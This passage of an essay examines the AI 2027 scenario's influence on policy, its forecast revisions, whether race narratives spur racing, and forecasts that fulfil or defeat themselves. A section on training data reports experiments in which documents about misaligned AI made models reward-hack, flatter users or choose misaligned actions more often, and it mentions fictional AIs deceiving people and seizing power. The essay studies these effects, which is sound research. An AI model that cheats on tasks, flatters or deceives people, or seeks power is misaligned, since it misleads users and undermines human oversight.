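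That is close to the dilemma facing the Oversight Committee, so he may have taken it from the scenario. But in February 2025, two months before *AI 2027* came out, he had told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. He was already inclined to race, and his answer to Douthat sounds, if anything, less certain. The interview therefore doesn't show that the scenario influenced policy. Stronger evidence would be, for example, an official who changed position after reading it and gave it as the reason, or a law containing an idea that nobody in Washington had discussed before.

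Ordinary readers often mistook one possible course of events for a firm prediction, as when newspapers treated the year judged most likely as a promise. Clear labels seem to only partly prevent this. Citrini put a disclaimer in its opening lines, but journalists still wrote about its prediction. People who hear about a scenario secondhand may never see the disclaimer, while figures like "2027" and "38%" are short and easy to repeat.

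Later changes to the *AI 2027* forecasts somewhat damaged the team's credibility. In November 2025 Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the project should change its branding because its authors now thought 2030 more likely. The team could answer that its medians had never all been 2027, but by then an official had already formed an impression. The damage doesn't seem to have been permanent. The forecasts began to move earlier again in April 2026, and after a later update the blogger Zvi worried that people were overreacting, which suggests they still believed the forecasters. Nobody appears to have surveyed readers about the changes, so the effect on the wider public is unknown.

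A good forecaster should revise forecasts, and a team that had stuck to 2027 would have deserved less trust. Readers could keep up more easily if a scenario's home page showed its authors' current median forecast as prominently as its title.

### Does a story about a race encourage one?

Critics say that a vivid story about a race with China will make officials race harder. Readers can take *AI 2027* as a strong reason to go faster only if they believe its short timeline and dismiss the danger of misalignment. Those who believe both have a strong reason to want a treaty, because the people of both countries die in the race ending. Which response is more common depends on whether readers find the race or the misalignment more convincing, and officials who already see China as the main problem may find the race easier to accept.

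Kokotajlo replies that passengers on a bus heading for a cliff should warn the driver. This analogy is persuasive if the driver wants to stay alive and hasn't seen the cliff, but less so if there are two buses and each driver thinks the other bus will get across. His team's later scenario, *AI 2040*, is arguably a better answer, since it gives officials a detailed picture of the two countries stopping together.

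The dates give little support to the related charge that stories of all-powerful AI help companies to raise money by making investors want a share in it. OpenAI announced a funding round of up to $40 billion at the end of March 2025, days before *AI 2027* appeared, and its plans for data centres costing $500 billion dated from January. Its revenue has since grown so fast that investors have hardly needed such stories to justify investing. The scenario could still have attracted some extra money, and it may have helped to make talk of superintelligence respectable, but such effects would be almost impossible to separate from everything else that was raising valuations.

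The claim about racing would be much easier to test with an experiment. Researchers could give some readers only the race ending and others only the slowdown ending, then ask both groups whether their government should pause alone, seek a treaty or spend more on AI.

### AI stories in training data

Language models learn from text on the internet, including stories in which AIs deceive people and seize power. Some researchers worry that a model trained on enough of these stories will learn that AIs behave this way and do the same. If they are right, each new takeover scenario that is published makes a real takeover slightly more likely.

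In 2025 Nathan Hu and colleagues at Anthropic wrote two sets of synthetic documents about reward hacking, which means getting a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. One set claimed that the company's Claude models often do this, and the other claimed that they never do. Neither set included demonstrations. Models trained on the first set cheated more, for instance by telling users what they wanted to hear, but later training of the kind companies normally use removed the most serious behaviour.

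For a 2026 paper called *Alignment Pretraining*, Cameron Tice and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying how much text about AI the training data contained. They then described situations to the models and counted how often each model chose a misaligned action over an acceptable one.

| Training data | Misaligned choices |
|---|---:|
| Ordinary data | 45% |
| Extra documents about misaligned AI | About 51% |
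| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% |

So text about AI can affect how a model behaves, and further training reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it. The good documents removed 36 percentage points, while the bad ones added only about 6, perhaps because ordinary data already describes plenty of sinister AIs. These were small models answering questions about what they would do. We don't know whether a much larger model doing real work for weeks would respond the same way.

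Neither experiment tested *AI 2027*, and a single scenario is a tiny part of a modern model's training data. If the scenario and its supplements come to 100,000 tokens (the fragments of words that models process) and the model trains on 10 trillion, they make up one part in 100 million. A thousand copies and commentaries would make up one part in 100,000. The synthetic documents in the experiments were a far larger share of the training data.

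The AI Futures Project has said it isn't worried about misalignment as a self-fulfilling prophecy. This fits its account of Agent-4, whose goals come from later training that rewards results, not from anything the model has read. The 2026 results suggest that the team should be a little more worried, but they don't give it much reason to stop publishing. Human readers would lose the warning if nobody wrote it, and companies can filter takeover stories out of their training data or add better ones. The experiment suggests that adding better ones works well.

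### Why a warning that works looks like an error

Publishing a forecast can change what it predicts. The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948. His example was a sound bank that fails because everyone hears a rumour that it is failing and withdraws their money. A forecast can also defeat itself, if people who believe it act to prevent what it describes.

Suppose a disaster has a 50% chance of happening if nobody warns of it, and that a published forecast alarms people enough to lower that chance by half a percentage point for every point in the forecast.

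| Published forecast | Chance of disaster afterwards |
|---:|---:|
| 0% | 50% |
| 20% | 40% |
| 33% | 33% |
| 50% | 25% |
| 80% | 10% |

If the forecaster publishes her honest estimate of a 50% chance of disaster, readers' reactions lower the real chance to 25%, which makes her forecast wrong. The only accurate forecast she can publish is 33%, which allows for its own effect. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, showed that such a forecast exists under fairly general conditions. But finding it requires predicting how readers will react, which may be harder than predicting the disaster.

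The table also shows that the most useful forecast can differ from the most accurate one. Publishing 80% makes the world safest, but the forecaster should then expect a very poor score of 0.58 on the yes-or-no Brier scale, where lower is better, against 0.22 for publishing 33%. If she cares only about her score, she will warn too little. A forecaster who cares only about preventing the disaster has a motive to exaggerate, but exaggeration stops working once readers notice it, and they will discount her next warning too.

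Even in hindsight, it is hard to tell a warning that worked from one that was never needed. Governments and companies spent enormous sums before 2000 to stop computers from misreading the new year's date, and very little went wrong. Many engineers credit the preparation, but sceptics point out that countries that had done far less also avoided serious trouble. If humanity avoids an AI takeover, nobody will be able to make a similar comparison with a world that ignored *AI 2027*.

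Forecasters can reduce the problem by giving a separate forecast for each possible response. A forecast such as "a 50% chance if no government acts, and 10% if the US and China agree to pause" doesn't become wrong when somebody acts on it. But only the forecast whose condition comes true can be scored, and people can disagree about whether a half-hearted pause counts as a pause. Forecasters could also seal some of their forecasts until the dates have passed. A scenario that nobody has read can't frighten investors, encourage a race or end up in training data, so reactions to it couldn't have caused its errors. But it couldn't warn anyone either, so a team would need to publish some scenarios and seal others.
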